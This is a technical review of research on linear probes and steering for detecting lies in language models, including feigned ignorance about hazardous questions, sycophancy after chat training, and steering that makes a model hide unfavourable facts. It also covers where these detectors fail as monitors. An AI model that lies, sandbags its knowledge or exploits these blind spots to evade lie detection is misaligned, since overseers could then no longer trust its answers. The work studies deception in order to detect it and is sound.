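The ordinary cosine similarity between the directions of two probes is a poor guide to whether they transfer between domains. It was close to 0 for most pairs of domains, including pairs that transferred almost perfectly.

The trouble is that it treats every direction in activation space alike. Llama's activations have 8,192 coordinates, but in these datasets most of the variance lay along fewer than 100 or 200 directions. Two probes can have very different weights along the thousands of other directions and still give nearly the same scores, because the activations barely vary there. Ying and colleagues therefore weight the comparison by Σ, the covariance matrix of the test data:

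weighted cosine = (w_A · Σw_B) / √((w_A · Σw_A)(w_B · Σw_B))

Here w_A and w_B are the weights of the two probes. They call this the Mahalanobis cosine similarity.

The directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, so their ordinary cosine similarity is 0. If the first coordinate has a variance of 100, the second has a variance of 1, and the two are uncorrelated, the numerator of the weighted cosine is 100 − 1 = 99. Each term under the square root is 100 + 1 = 101, so the weighted cosine is 99/101, or 0.98. An activation of (10, 1) gets scores of 11 and 9 from the two probes, and (−10, 1) gets −9 and −11. The probes agree because the first coordinate dominates both scores.

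Whitening the activations, which means rescaling them so that every direction has a variance of 1, gives the same number. This divides the first coordinate by 10, so the first weight has to grow tenfold to keep the scores the same. The directions become (10, 1) and (10, −1), and their ordinary cosine similarity is 0.98. In 2021, Jörn Diedrichsen, Kriegeskorte and other neuroscientists had already used whitening to improve comparisons between the distance tables of representational similarity analysis. Ying and colleagues apply the idea to the weights of probes.

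Across pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in the AUROC of transferred probes (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. In simulations with five kinds of data, R² was always at least 0.95 for the weighted cosine but fell as low as 0.01 for the ordinary one.

This near-perfect fit is less surprising than it looks, because the weighted cosine equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, and one of those probes was trained on the target domain. If that probe is almost perfect, its scores nearly equal the labels, so the weighted cosine measures how well the other probe's scores match the labels, which is close to what AUROC measures.

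Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) make this point in *The Geometry of Lies* after repeating the analysis with different lies. For ordinary probes, they found an R² of 0.82 with the weighted cosine and 0.19 with the plain one, but correlating a probe's scores directly with the labels gave 0.93. For directions computed from different sets of role-play questions, the weighted cosine gave 0.67 and the plain one 0.41.

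The weighted cosine helps explain transfer after the fact, but it can't be used to predict how well a detector will work on a new kind of lie, because computing it requires labeled examples of that kind of lie. It does show that a plain cosine near 0 is weak evidence that a model represents truth separately in two domains.

### Removing shared directions

To look for the spectrum directly, Ying and colleagues removed directions from the activations in stages. They trained a probe on all domains, removed its direction, and trained another on what was left. The first direction classified 85% to 100% of examples correctly in each domain, and the next few also worked in all of them. The researchers then removed directions shared by smaller groups of domains. Finally, they trained probes on single domains, most of which performed well on their own domain but close to chance on the others.

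These last directions carry real information, since they work on new examples, but it is less certain that the information is about truth. Removing everything the domains share also removes much of what a truth direction should detect. The remaining information could include patterns left by the model that wrote the false statements, such as how it altered a definition.

In another experiment, they erased everything a linear probe could use to detect one of the five truth types, then retrained probes on the rest. Each probe still worked on its own domain but now transferred well to some domains and not at all to others. The pattern depended on which type they had erased, as one would expect if the types share overlapping sets of directions.

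Ying and colleagues fitted a simple model to these results, and the fit gave the most weight to directions shared by three to six domains. This is only a fit, although they call it a mathematical validation. They assumed that a probe's performance is the sum of contributions from separate groups of directions, and the fitting method favors explanations with few groups.

### From base models to chat models

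Chat models tend to be more sycophantic than the base models they come from. Ying and colleagues found that truth probes are worse at detecting sycophantic lying after post-training. In Llama 70B, probes trained on the other truth types had an AUROC of 0.74 in the base model and 0.62 in the chat model. In the 8B version, the AUROC fell from 0.74 to 0.59. The weights of the truth and sycophancy probes were also less similar in the chat models.

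For two Qwen models, the drop appeared only when Ying and colleagues regularized the probes more strongly, that is, penalized large weights more heavily. The size of the effect so depends partly on how one fits the probe. Even the 0.74 in the base models is too low for a reliable detector.

The researchers suggest that post-training makes models more sycophantic by separating their representation of sycophancy from that of other falsehoods. The causation could also run the other way. Training that rewards agreement might teach a model to defer to experts, and its activations would then differ from those for ordinary falsehoods because it no longer treats the expert's answer as false. Testing the researchers' explanation would require moving the two representations closer together in a chat model and checking whether it became less sycophantic.

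### Lies about not knowing

Al Zami and colleagues studied lies that the models wrote themselves, taken from the Liars' Bench benchmark. In the benchmark's hardest dataset, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, although earlier tests have shown that it knows, so the denial is both a refusal and a lie.

They tried a detector that other researchers had published for smaller models. It uses no examples of lies. Instead, a model plays eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a fact checker. The difference between the two groups' means gives a persona direction. On the feigned-ignorance data, this direction had an AUROC of 0.148 in Llama 3.3 70B, so it usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

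That figure comes from layer 20 of 80, the layer the benchmark uses. At layer 40, the AUROC was 0.593, which is still poor. Al Zami and colleagues trace the failure to the characters, who deceive by controlling what they disclose and never by claiming ignorance. When the researchers added four roles that falsely claim ignorance, along with six honest counterparts, the AUROC at layer 40 rose to 0.912.

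But the improved direction was mostly detecting the words of a denial. Of the 139 lies in the dataset, 125 deny knowledge, compared with 135 of the 2,000 honest answers. A rule that flags every denial, without using any activations, therefore has an AUROC of 0.916. Random directions can do well for the same reason. Al Zami and colleagues drew 1,000 of them, and the middle 95% of their AUROCs reached as high as 0.926. A direction computed from the ten new roles alone flagged 88% of the lies, but also 95% of the honest denials.

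For a fairer test, the researchers kept only the replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." Some of these are lies and some are honest, so the wording can't distinguish them. The researchers also built a knowledge direction from 60 questions the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as ones about unrecorded details of real places. They put the same denials after every question, then took the difference between the average activations for the two sets.

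The table gives AUROC at the middle layer of four models. The last column shows the upper end of the range for random directions. In Gemma, the replies share only an opening sentence.

| Model | Lies / honest | Extended persona direction | Knowledge direction | Probe trained on instructed lies | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78 / 112 | 0.721 | 0.793 | 0.779 | 0.733 |
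| Mistral Small 3.1 | 494 / 729 | 0.760 | 0.840 | 0.766 | 0.755 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 435 / 128 | 0.518 | 0.602 | 0.543 | 0.584 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 34 / 85 | 0.624 | 0.585 | 0.481 | 0.622 |

The knowledge direction clearly beats the random ones in Llama and Mistral, barely beats them in Qwen, and does not beat them in Gemma, where there are few lies to test. In Llama, it does no better than a probe trained on honest and deceptive versions of the same statements. The replies are identical, but the model knows the answers to one group of questions and not to the other, and the two groups may also differ in topic or difficulty. The direction could be responding to those differences rather than to lying.

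Outside this dataset, the persona direction did better. With the ten added roles, it averaged an AUROC of 0.916 in Llama when transferred between kinds of lie, compared with 0.732 for ordinary probes trained on one dataset. It also beat those probes in Mistral and Gemma, but not in Qwen, where it scored 0.453. When Al Zami and colleagues left out the feigned-ignorance data, the direction that transferred best in Llama used no deceptive characters. It contrasted sycophantic characters with blunt ones and scored 0.936. The persona directions may therefore respond to a manner of speaking that often accompanies lies.

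In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami and colleagues also tried more varied training data, expanding the role-play from 30 questions to 150 that covered many types of deception. A direction computed from all 150 did worse (0.881) than one from the best single family of questions (0.911). This is compatible with the success of joint training in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. A trained probe can give more weight to whatever works in every domain, while a difference of averages weights every example equally, so unhelpful questions dilute the rest.

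A probe with a high AUROC may still be inadequate as a monitor. At layer 40, the probe trained on instructed lies had an AUROC of 0.936 on the feigned-ignorance data, but it caught none of the 139 lies when the threshold was set to flag 1% of answers to ordinary instructions.

### Monitoring and steering

A direction can detect falsehoods well but be poor at changing what a model says. Ying and colleagues tested this in Llama 3.1 8B with 1,024 factual questions. For each question, they measured how steering changed the gap in log-probability between the correct answer and a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name.

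Steering along directions specific to one domain widened the gap between the correct and wrong answers by 0.05 on average, while steering along the general direction narrowed it by 0.07. These effects are small, equivalent to raising the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by about 5% or lowering them by about 7%. Steering mostly changed how strongly the model favored answers it already preferred and rarely corrected a wrong one. Ying and colleagues don't report a comparison with random directions, so it is hard to know how much of the effect would come from steering by the same amount in any direction.

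They suggest that the general direction is a mixture of domain-specific ones, and that the model uses only the specific ones to produce its answers. In the toy example, the probe with weights 3 and 1 detects false statements in both domains. Steering a geography statement along those weights would also push it along the second coordinate, which has no role in geography but might affect something else. The choice of test also matters, because many of the domain-specific directions came from datasets of facts, which resemble the test questions, whereas the general direction also had to fit the sycophancy data. The direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm than the general one.

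A probe's weights can be a poor choice for steering even within one domain. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation is the sum of falsehood and topic, and the second is topic alone. Subtracting the second from the first recovers falsehood exactly, so the best weights are (1, −1). But a false statement differs from a true one on the same topic by (1, 0), so steering along (1, −1) would change the topic too. A probe can be used for monitoring if its output reliably correlates with falsehood, but steering works only if later layers respond to the change as intended.

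Al Zami and colleagues found a direction with nearly the opposite properties. They tested Llama 3.3 70B in 27 role-play scenarios where it had a reason to hide an unfavorable fact. Without steering, it disclosed the fact about 48% of the time, counting partial disclosures as half. Steering toward the deceptive characters reduced this to 20%, whether they used the published persona direction or the version with ten more roles. Two random directions had almost no effect.

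The published direction can make a model more secretive, even though it misses feigned ignorance. The probe trained on instructed lies ranked those same lies well but reduced disclosure only to 39%, a change that could be due to chance. The steered answers took on the manner of the deceptive characters, so the persona direction may change how the model speaks more than whether it intends to deceive. The experiment also used only one answer per scenario, and a single AI system judged them all.

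## Three ways to count the dimensions of correctness

Truth probes often fail outside the domain they were trained on, but within a single domain the separation between correct and incorrect answers can be very simple. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counts the dimensions of correctness in three ways, using 11 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters. It reports 8 to 12 dimensions for the whole cloud of activations, 2 to 8 for the subspace that best separates correct from incorrect answers, and at most 5 for the subspace where an intervention flips a prediction.

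Most of their experiments use TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions with correct and incorrect answers. The researchers gave each model a question and an answer, and recorded the activation at the last token. The labels mark whether the answer is correct, regardless of what the model believes.

### The whole cloud

Cho and colleagues measured the cloud with an estimator from Levina and Bickel, in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension*. It relies on how quickly neighbors accumulate around a point. Doubling the radius of a search takes in about twice as many points on a line, four times as many on a sheet and eight times as many in a solid. If the k nearest neighbors of a point lie at distances T₁ ≤ T₂ ≤ … ≤ Tₖ, the estimated dimension at that point is

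m = (k − 1) / [ln(Tₖ/T₁) + ln(Tₖ/T₂) + … + ln(Tₖ/Tₖ₋₁)]

For three neighbors at distances 1, 2 and 4, the logarithms are ln 4 = 1.39 and ln 2 = 0.69. They add up to 2.08, so the estimate is 2/2.08, or about 0.96, which is close to the dimension of a line. If the distances are 1, 1.41 and 2 instead, each logarithm is half as large and the estimate doubles to 1.92. In a space with many dimensions, the farthest of the k neighbors is barely farther away than the nearest.

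An estimate from one point is very noisy. Levina and Bickel give its standard deviation as roughly m/√(k − 3), where m is the true dimension and k is the number of neighbors, so it is about 2.4 when m = 10 and k = 20. They therefore average over all points and over a range of k. The result still depends on scale, because a line with a little noise looks one-dimensional from a distance and two-dimensional up close. In one of their simulations, 100 highly correlated points looked like a line, while 2,000 points from the same distribution filled out the space around it. The estimate is also too low when the true dimension is high, since few points then have close neighbors.

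In Cho and colleagues' models, the cloud had 20 to 55 dimensions in early layers and 8 to 12 at the layer where correctness was easiest to detect. Mistral 7B was an exception, with more than 80 dimensions in the last layers. Detection tended to be better when the cloud had fewer dimensions, but the number of dimensions accounted for only 18% of the variation in AUROC.

A label-free measure can easily miss the difference between correct and incorrect answers. If correct answers lie on one flat sheet and incorrect ones on a parallel sheet, the local dimension is 2 on both. In 2024, Yin, Srinivasa and Chang proposed predicting truthfulness from the local dimension around each answer, estimated from a pool of correct and incorrect answers. When Cho and colleagues tried this on nine models, the AUROC was only 0.51 to 0.58, even though they chose the sign of the score to favor the method.

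### The subspace that separates the answers

To find a subspace that does separate the answers, Cho and colleagues used partial least squares (PLS), which works like PCA but takes the labels into account:

1. Center the activations, and label each answer 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not.
2. Weight each coordinate by its covariance with the label. These weights give the first component.
3. Subtract from the activations whatever the first component predicts.
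4. Repeat on the remainder until there are as many components as the researcher wants.

With two classes, the covariances are proportional to the differences between the class averages, so the first component is the difference of means. The researchers then trained a linear probe on 1 to 32 components and tested it on new questions. Every model did best with 2 to 8 components and got worse with more. GPT-2, the smallest, had an AUROC of 0.718 with one component, 0.758 with three and 0.621 with 32. Qwen2.5 14B fell much less, from 0.951 to 0.939.

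A linear probe always scores activations along a single direction, whatever subspace it was trained in, so this result doesn't mean that the models represent correctness along 2 to 8 separate directions. In the earlier example, one coordinate was falsehood plus topic and another was topic alone. The difference of means picks out only the first coordinate, and a second component lets the probe subtract the topic. PLS then needs two dimensions, although falsehood is the only property being detected.

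The best number of components also depends on the amount of data, because each added component makes it easier for the probe to overfit the training set. In a second experiment on Qwen2 7B, the probe performed best on TruthfulQA with 12 components, compared with 5 in the main experiment, and on three other datasets with 2, 3 and 5. The differences around these peaks were often within the noise.

### Two averages are enough

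An even simpler rule works inside the PLS subspace. It averages the activations for correct and incorrect answers separately, then assigns a new answer to whichever average is closer. The boundary is the flat surface halfway between the two averages. In nine models, this rule came within 0.02 AUROC of a trained probe. It also needs few labels. In GPT-2, it reached an AUROC of 0.69 with 25 labeled examples and 0.78 with 200.

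Allowing curved boundaries made little difference. Neither a nearest-neighbor vote nor a support vector machine with a nonlinear kernel beat the linear probe's AUROC by more than 0.002 in any model. In Qwen2 7B, splitting each class into two or three clusters with separate averages lowered the AUROC by 0.024 and 0.013, respectively. A classifier that allowed the two classes to have different spreads gained 0.010, so the classes may differ slightly in shape.

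This is close to the direct comparison missing from Hildebrandt and colleagues' study of refusal, but it could miss some nonlinear structure. PLS selects directions along which the class averages differ, so it would miss a ring of incorrect answers around correct ones, where the two averages coincide. The nonlinear classifiers therefore operated only in a subspace chosen for linear separation. PLS did not create that separation, however, since the difference of means in the full space already had an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.91.

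### Swapping parts of an activation

Cho and colleagues base their causal count on distributed alignment search (DAS), which tests whether a network computes a particular intermediate variable. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method. One of its examples is a tiny network that decides whether two inputs are both 1. The network stores the inputs (0, 1) as (−0.34, 0.94) and (1, 1) as (0.60, 1.28), and answers yes if the stored numbers add up to more than 1.8.

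Suppose an experimenter runs the network on (0, 1) but wants it to proceed as if the first input were 1. Copying the first stored number from the other run gives (0.60, 0.94), which adds up to 1.54, so the output is still no. The copy fails because the network has rotated the inputs by 20 degrees, so each stored number mixes both inputs. If the experimenter undoes the rotation, copies the first coordinate and rotates again, the stored numbers become (0.60, 1.28). They add up to 1.88, and the output changes to yes.

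In a real network the right rotation is unknown, so DAS learns it by gradient descent while the network stays fixed. It rotates the activations for two inputs, copies k coordinates from one to the other, rotates back and runs the remaining layers. It then adjusts the rotation until the output changes as the hypothesis predicts. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the usual score, which is how often the network produces the predicted answer on new pairs of inputs. DAS does not choose k, and *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) notes that researchers have to search for it by hand.

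A high score can be misleading. Geiger and colleagues applied DAS to untrained random networks that performed a task at chance, and in very wide networks it still found rotations that somewhat manipulated the output. In a trained language model, they found a subspace that seemed to represent whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal", but it consisted almost entirely of two parts that recorded which words were present.

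Cho and colleagues ran their version on stored activations from five models. They swapped coordinates between correct and incorrect answers and trained the rotation to flip a classifier's prediction, but they never put the altered activations back into the language models. The experiment therefore measures how many dimensions control the classifier's prediction, which may differ from the number that control what the models write.

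The table compares AUROC for PLS and DAS, with the best number of dimensions in brackets:

| Model | PLS, 1 dimension | PLS, best | DAS, 1 dimension | DAS, best | DAS, 32 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.718 | 0.758 (3) | 0.751 | 0.762 (5) | 0.735 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.750 | 0.791 (3) | 0.784 | 0.784 (1) | 0.750 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.887 | 0.919 (5) | 0.943 | 0.944 (3) | 0.935 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.860 | 0.902 (5) | 0.924 | 0.927 (3) | 0.906 |
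| Qwen2 7B | 0.828 | 0.896 (5) | 0.909 | 0.916 (3) | 0.894 |

Cho and colleagues conclude from the peaks that the causal effect occupies at most five dimensions. But the result for one dimension is always within about 0.01 of the peak, and in the three larger models a single DAS direction does better than the best PLS subspace. The evidence is therefore about as consistent with one dimension as with five.

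Their steering experiment does test the model itself. In Qwen2 7B, moving activations along the probe's direction changed the error rate on new questions from 61% at one extreme to 52% at the other, while random directions changed it by less than one point. Five other models showed effects of 3 to 10 points. The researchers scored answers by their word overlap with TruthfulQA's correct and incorrect answers, so some of the change could be in wording rather than correctness. They acknowledge that steering along one direction can't show how many others would work.

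Erasing the signal cannot establish the number of dimensions either, because the number of directions one has to remove depends heavily on how one chooses them. Removing one well-chosen direction reduced the AUROC to chance in all five models tested, which is possible for any two classes that differ by a shift in their averages. Repeatedly training a probe and removing its direction still left an AUROC of 0.75 in Qwen2 7B after 32 rounds.

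*From Directions to Cones* (2025) uses a test closer to a causal count. It has models answer yes or no to factual statements and looks for several directions that affect those answers when added or ablated, much as Wollschläger and colleagues did for refusal.

### What the probe detects

All the dimension counts come from answers that the researchers supplied. To check how much this matters, Cho and colleagues used multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA, where they could score the model's own choice exactly. In Qwen2 7B, the detector had an AUROC of 0.957 on supplied answers but only 0.688 on answers the model chose. For free-form answers, two automatic judges disagreed so often about which were correct that the researchers didn't report a result.

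Transfer between datasets was also weak. Probes trained on TruthfulQA averaged between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other datasets, depending on the model. As in Ying and colleagues' experiments, joint training helped, raising the average to between 0.73 and 0.91 in the five chat models tested.

When Cho and colleagues asked Qwen2 7B whether TruthfulQA answers were correct, the probability it gave to "Yes" had an AUROC of 0.48, compared with 0.93 for distance to the two averages. On the other three datasets, the two methods were within about 0.03 of each other. The gap on TruthfulQA does not necessarily mean that models represent an answer as false even when they would give it themselves, because a model may represent one of the dataset's misconceptions as a well-known myth, or just as the sort of thing people say, without representing it as false.

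The controls don't rule this out. Answer length alone gave an AUROC of 0.54, and the probe still worked when the researchers rephrased the answers. But the rephrasing only added openings such as "The answer is". A classifier trained on the text of the answers, like the ones Tsatsos used for harmful prompts, would be a better comparison.

### Truth and negation

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, had earlier arrived at two dimensions by varying the grammar of the statements. Earlier probes that failed on negated statements had learned only from affirmative ones, such as "The city of Bhopal is in India". Bürger and colleagues collected statements on six topics, added a negated version of each, and fitted a simple formula to the activations of Llama 3 8B:

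activation ≈ topic average + τ · t_G + τp · t_P

Here τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general direction t_G points from false to true for both affirmative and negated statements. Along t_P, true statements score higher than false ones when both are affirmative, and lower when both are negated.

The formula shows why the earlier probes failed. Suppose t_G is (1, 0), t_P is (0, 2), and the topic average is zero. True affirmative statements then lie at (1, 2) and false ones at (−1, −2), while true negated statements lie at (1, −2) and false ones at (−1, 2). A difference of means computed from affirmative statements points along (1, 2). A probe using this direction scores the true affirmative statement 5 and the false one −5, but it scores the true negated statement −3 and the false one 3, so it misclassifies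 both negated statements. The first coordinate alone classifies all four correctly.

In Llama, t_G classified both affirmative and negated statements well on topics left out of the fitting, while t_P got nearly all the negated ones wrong. Bürger and colleagues then ran PCA on the average activations for true and false statements in each topic. The first two components accounted for just over 60% of the variance, and adding statements joined by "and" or "or" produced no important third component. But a probe could still separate true from false statements about cities after the researchers removed both directions, so the remaining variance is not all noise. This suggests that many topics share two directions, and that a model can have others that work in only one topic.

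The count also depends on which statements a study includes. If none are negated, t_G and t_P always change together and look like one direction. Cho and colleagues did not study negation, so their 2 to 8 dimensions can't be matched with the two dimensions in Bürger and colleagues' work.

### Linear and nonlinear probes for lies

*How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) counts a false output as a lie only if the model demonstrably knows the truth. Neither TruthfulQA nor a list of statements about cities meets that standard, because their labels are based on facts about the world rather than on what the model knows.

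In a small test of lying, Bürger and colleagues put Llama 3 8B in role-play scenarios, such as selling a house with hidden termites, and sorted its replies by hand. A detector based on t_G and grammatical polarity correctly classified 95% of the 49 clear lies and 55 clear truths, compared with 79% for an ordinary linear probe.

That advantage disappeared in a harder test. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained probes on synthetic fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, and tested them on four sets of lies from the Liars' Bench benchmark, each with some check on what the model knows or believes. In one set, the model tries to convince a user of something false about itself, such as that it is human. In another, it denies knowing the user's gender, which it has been trained to keep secret. The other two sets cover hazardous topics. In one of these, the model chooses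 an answer it had previously rejected, and in the other it denies knowledge it has.

The table gives AUROC for Mistral Small 3.1 at about two-thirds of its depth. The two-dimensional probe uses truth and polarity, and the quadratic probe can also use products of pairs of coordinates. The probe in the last row was trained on half of the test dataset.

| Probe | False self-description | Secret gender | Wrong hazardous answer | Denied hazardous knowledge |
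|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Difference of means | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Two-dimensional | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| Quadratic | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| Linear, same dataset | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

Averaged over all four datasets and a second, shallower layer, the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.47, the two-dimensional one 0.48 and the quadratic one 0.42. In Gemma 2 27B, the quadratic probe did better than the linear one (0.54 against 0.49), but mostly because it was near chance on denied knowledge while the linear probe was well below chance. Moustafa and colleagues don't report significance tests, so small differences in either model may be noise.

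The difference of means scored 0.44 on false self-descriptions, while the linear probe scored 0.84. The difference of means may be enough when training and test examples come from the same dataset, as in Cho and colleagues' experiments, but it can be a poor choice when the two sets contain different kinds of falsehood.

When tested on denied knowledge, every probe trained on other kinds of lies ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Moustafa and colleagues infer that the model represents fabrication and false denial in opposite ways. A simpler explanation is that the probes associate substantive claims with deception, because most of the lies they were trained on are substantive claims. Al Zami and colleagues found that most lies in the denied-knowledge set deny knowledge and most honest replies don't, so such a probe would rank these replies backward without detecting anything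 about honesty.

The last row shows that lies can be separated from honest answers in the activations far better than the transferred probes suggest. The probe in that row had other advantages besides its training data. It read the activations after a follow-up question asking whether the last response was deceptive, and it could use any incidental difference between the two groups in that dataset. Still, it is linear, and it ranked responses essentially perfectly on two of the datasets, so separating those lies doesn't require a curved boundary. There is more room for a nonlinear probe to improve the result on the wrong hazardous answers, but Moustafa and colleagues did not train one on that dataset.

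## Stability of deceptive answers and steering along curved paths

Probes can detect some lies from a model's activations, but they don't show whether the shape of those activations limits what the model does. Neuroscientists have tested for such a limit in motor cortex by giving monkeys tasks that required different patterns of neural activity and seeing which tasks the monkeys could learn.

### Learning inside and outside a manifold

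Sadtler, Quick and colleagues (2014), in *Neural constraints on learning*, had two monkeys move a cursor toward targets using only signals from 85 to 91 electrodes in motor cortex. Each day, the researchers found a flat, 10-dimensional space that captured how the signals tended to rise and fall together, which they called the intrinsic manifold. They gave the monkey a mapping from neural activity to cursor velocity that it could use well, then switched to a new one. The monkey could succeed with some new mappings by reusing activity patterns from inside the manifold, while others required patterns outside it.

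Suppose two neurons always fire at the same rate, and the cursor moves right when both fire fast and left when both fire slowly. If the experimenter reverses the directions, the monkey can swap the two patterns. If the cursor instead moves right only when the first neuron fires faster than the second, the monkey has to produce a pattern that its neurons have not been producing.

The monkeys had 400 or 600 trials to learn each new mapping. They generally regained good control of the cursor in the 42 sessions with mappings inside the manifold, but their performance stayed poor in the 54 sessions with mappings outside it. When the original mapping returned, performance dropped briefly after the inside mappings but not after the outside ones, a sign that the monkeys had adapted to the inside mappings. The two kinds of mapping were equally hard to use at first, lay at similar angles to the original,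 and required similar changes in the tuning of individual neurons.

This is good evidence that the manifold reflects a real constraint, at least over a few hours. Sadtler and colleagues suggest that monkeys might learn the mappings outside the manifold with several days of practice. Because the manifold was flat by construction, the experiment doesn't test whether curvature matters.

### How easily deceptive answers flip

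In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) looked for a related constraint in language models by testing whether deceptive answers are less stable than honest ones. They gave Gemma, Qwen and Olmo models dilemmas with an honest and a deceptive option. In one, a manager praises you for a teammate's analysis, and correcting the manager would cost you a raise of $1,000 to $100,000. The model chooses option A or B, either immediately or after writing out its reasoning. A deceptive answer here is a recommendation to deceive, so the model can give one without asserting anything it represents as false.

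The models favored honesty about 80% of the time when they answered immediately, and more often when they reasoned first. Yuan and colleagues then reworded the dilemmas, sampled several reasoning traces for each one, and added a little random noise to the activations at every step of the reasoning. In all three tests, deceptive answers flipped to honest more often than honest ones flipped to deceptive. The researchers propose that deceptive answers occupy narrower regions of activation space, so a small change is more likely to move the model out of them.

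The higher share of honest answers can produce the same asymmetry. Suppose a model answers 100 dilemmas, 80 honestly and 20 deceptively, and then answers them all again with fresh random sampling. The two runs are interchangeable, so on average as many answers should switch from honest to deceptive as the other way. If eight switch each way, the flip rate is 8/80, or 10%, for honest answers and 8/20, or 40%, for deceptive ones. With this split, the deceptive rate is on average four times the honest rate, regardless of how many answers switch or the geometry inside the model.

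The argument also applies to paraphrases if the original wording is no more typical than the paraphrases. It applies less exactly to noise, but noise may work mainly by changing what the model writes in its reasoning. When the models answered immediately, noise had no significant effect except in Gemma 3 12B on one of the two datasets. Yuan and colleagues think this is because the noise could not build up over many steps.

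They also argue that the content of the reasoning can't fully explain why reasoning makes models more honest. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, read Gemma's reasoning with the final decision cut off and predicted the answer. It was right for about 97% of the traces that ended in honesty but only 53% of those that ended in deception, which the researchers describe as chance. But the two figures together show that the text is informative. Although Gemini leans toward predicting honesty, in a sample with 100 traces of each kind it would predict deception 56 times and be right 53 times.

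### Time in each state and paths between states

Yuan and colleagues tested the geometric explanation more directly in two ways. In one test, they stopped the reasoning after every sentence and made the model answer. A segment is a run of sentences after which the model gave the same answer. They used traces where reasoning had changed the model's immediate answer, with equal numbers changing in each direction. In Gemma 3 4B, honest segments were longer than deceptive ones. Both kinds tended to lengthen as the reasoning went on, but the trend was stronger for honest segments (a rank correlation of 0.77 between length and position, against 0.57 for deceptive segments).

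However, among segments whose answer the model later abandoned, honest and deceptive ones were about equally short. The models also often switched to honesty as soon as they were told to reason, before writing any sentences. Honest segments could therefore start earlier and run longer, which has more to do with the instruction than with how stable the answer is.

The other test examined the space between traces. The researchers paired traces that ended in the same kind of answer and the same letter, took each one's last-layer activation just before the letter, and moved from one activation to the other along an arc. A path survives if the probability of the letter stays above 0.5 throughout. The table shows survival rates with no noise and with noise about as large as the activations, along with the average cosine similarity between paired activations.

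| Model | Honest pairs, no noise | Deceptive pairs, no noise | Honest pairs, noise | Deceptive pairs, noise | Similarity, honest / deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 4B | 100% | 100% | 89.6% | 85.4% | 0.99 / 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 100% | 100% | 99.7% | 98.7% | 0.95 / 0.94 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 100% | 83.9% | 99.5% | 83.9% | 0.94 / 0.88 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 100% | 49.7% | 87.4% | 38.4% | 0.96 / 0.87 |

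Without noise, deceptive paths fail in only two of the four models. With noise, the gap between honest and deceptive paths in Qwen is eight paths out of 192, which could be chance. In Gemma 3 4B, a clear gap appears only with even more noise, when 98% of honest paths and 91% of deceptive ones survive.

The results don't fit a single narrow region well. Activations from a narrow region should resemble one another closely, but deceptive pairs are less alike than honest ones in exactly the two models where deceptive paths fail. In Gemma 3 12B, the average similarities correspond to angles of about 28 degrees for deceptive pairs and 20 degrees for honest ones. Noise should also easily push a model out of a narrow region, but it didn't lower the survival of deceptive paths in Gemma 3 12B. Yuan and colleagues also suggest that deceptive answers may form separate islands, which fits the similarity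 measurements better.

But there may be no gaps between islands. A model computes each token's score as a weighted sum of the coordinates of its final activation, then turns the scores into probabilities. If A scores 2 points higher than B at one final activation and 4 points higher at another, it scores 3 points higher halfway along the straight line between them. A's lead over every other token averages in the same way, so the probability of A never falls below the lower of its values at the two ends. Following an arc doesn't push it below 0.5 either.

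If the researchers interpolated these final activations, any path that failed without noise must have started or ended where the letter's probability was already 0.5 or lower. The survival rate would measure how confident the models were in their deceptive answers. Paths could have real gaps only if part of the network still had to process the interpolated activations.

A fairer test would compare honest and deceptive answers that the model gives with the same probability, and include dilemmas where it usually answers deceptively. If deceptive answers still flipped more often, neither their rarity nor the model's low confidence could explain the difference.

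### Moving along a curve

Manifold steering tests a more specific idea, that an intervention works better when it follows the shape of a model's natural activations. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, introduced the method and tested it on questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" in Llama 3.1 8B:

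1. Average the activations at one layer over all questions with the same answer. This gives seven points, one for each day.
2. Fit a smooth closed curve through the points.
3. Average the model's output probabilities in the same way, and fit a second curve to their square roots, which makes ordinary distance a sensible measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ.
4. Replace the activation for a question with points along a path from one day to another, and record the probabilities that the model then produces.

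For a path from h₀ to h₁, with t going from 0 to 1, the two kinds of steering are

straight: h(t) = (1 − t)h₀ + t·h₁

curved: h(t) = s((1 − t)u₀ + t·u₁)

Here u₀ and u₁ are the positions of the two days along the curve, and s converts a position into an activation.

If the seven days were evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the midpoint of the straight path from Monday to Thursday would be near the center. It would be between 0.81 and 1.22 from every day, so it would not clearly represent any of them. The midpoint of the curved path would be 0.45 from both Tuesday and Wednesday and farther from the other days.

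Llama's behavior largely matched this picture. Steering along the curve moved probability from each day to the next, while steering along the straight line made it jump between days that aren't neighbors. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* shows a case where straight-line steering moved some of the probability to words that aren't days.

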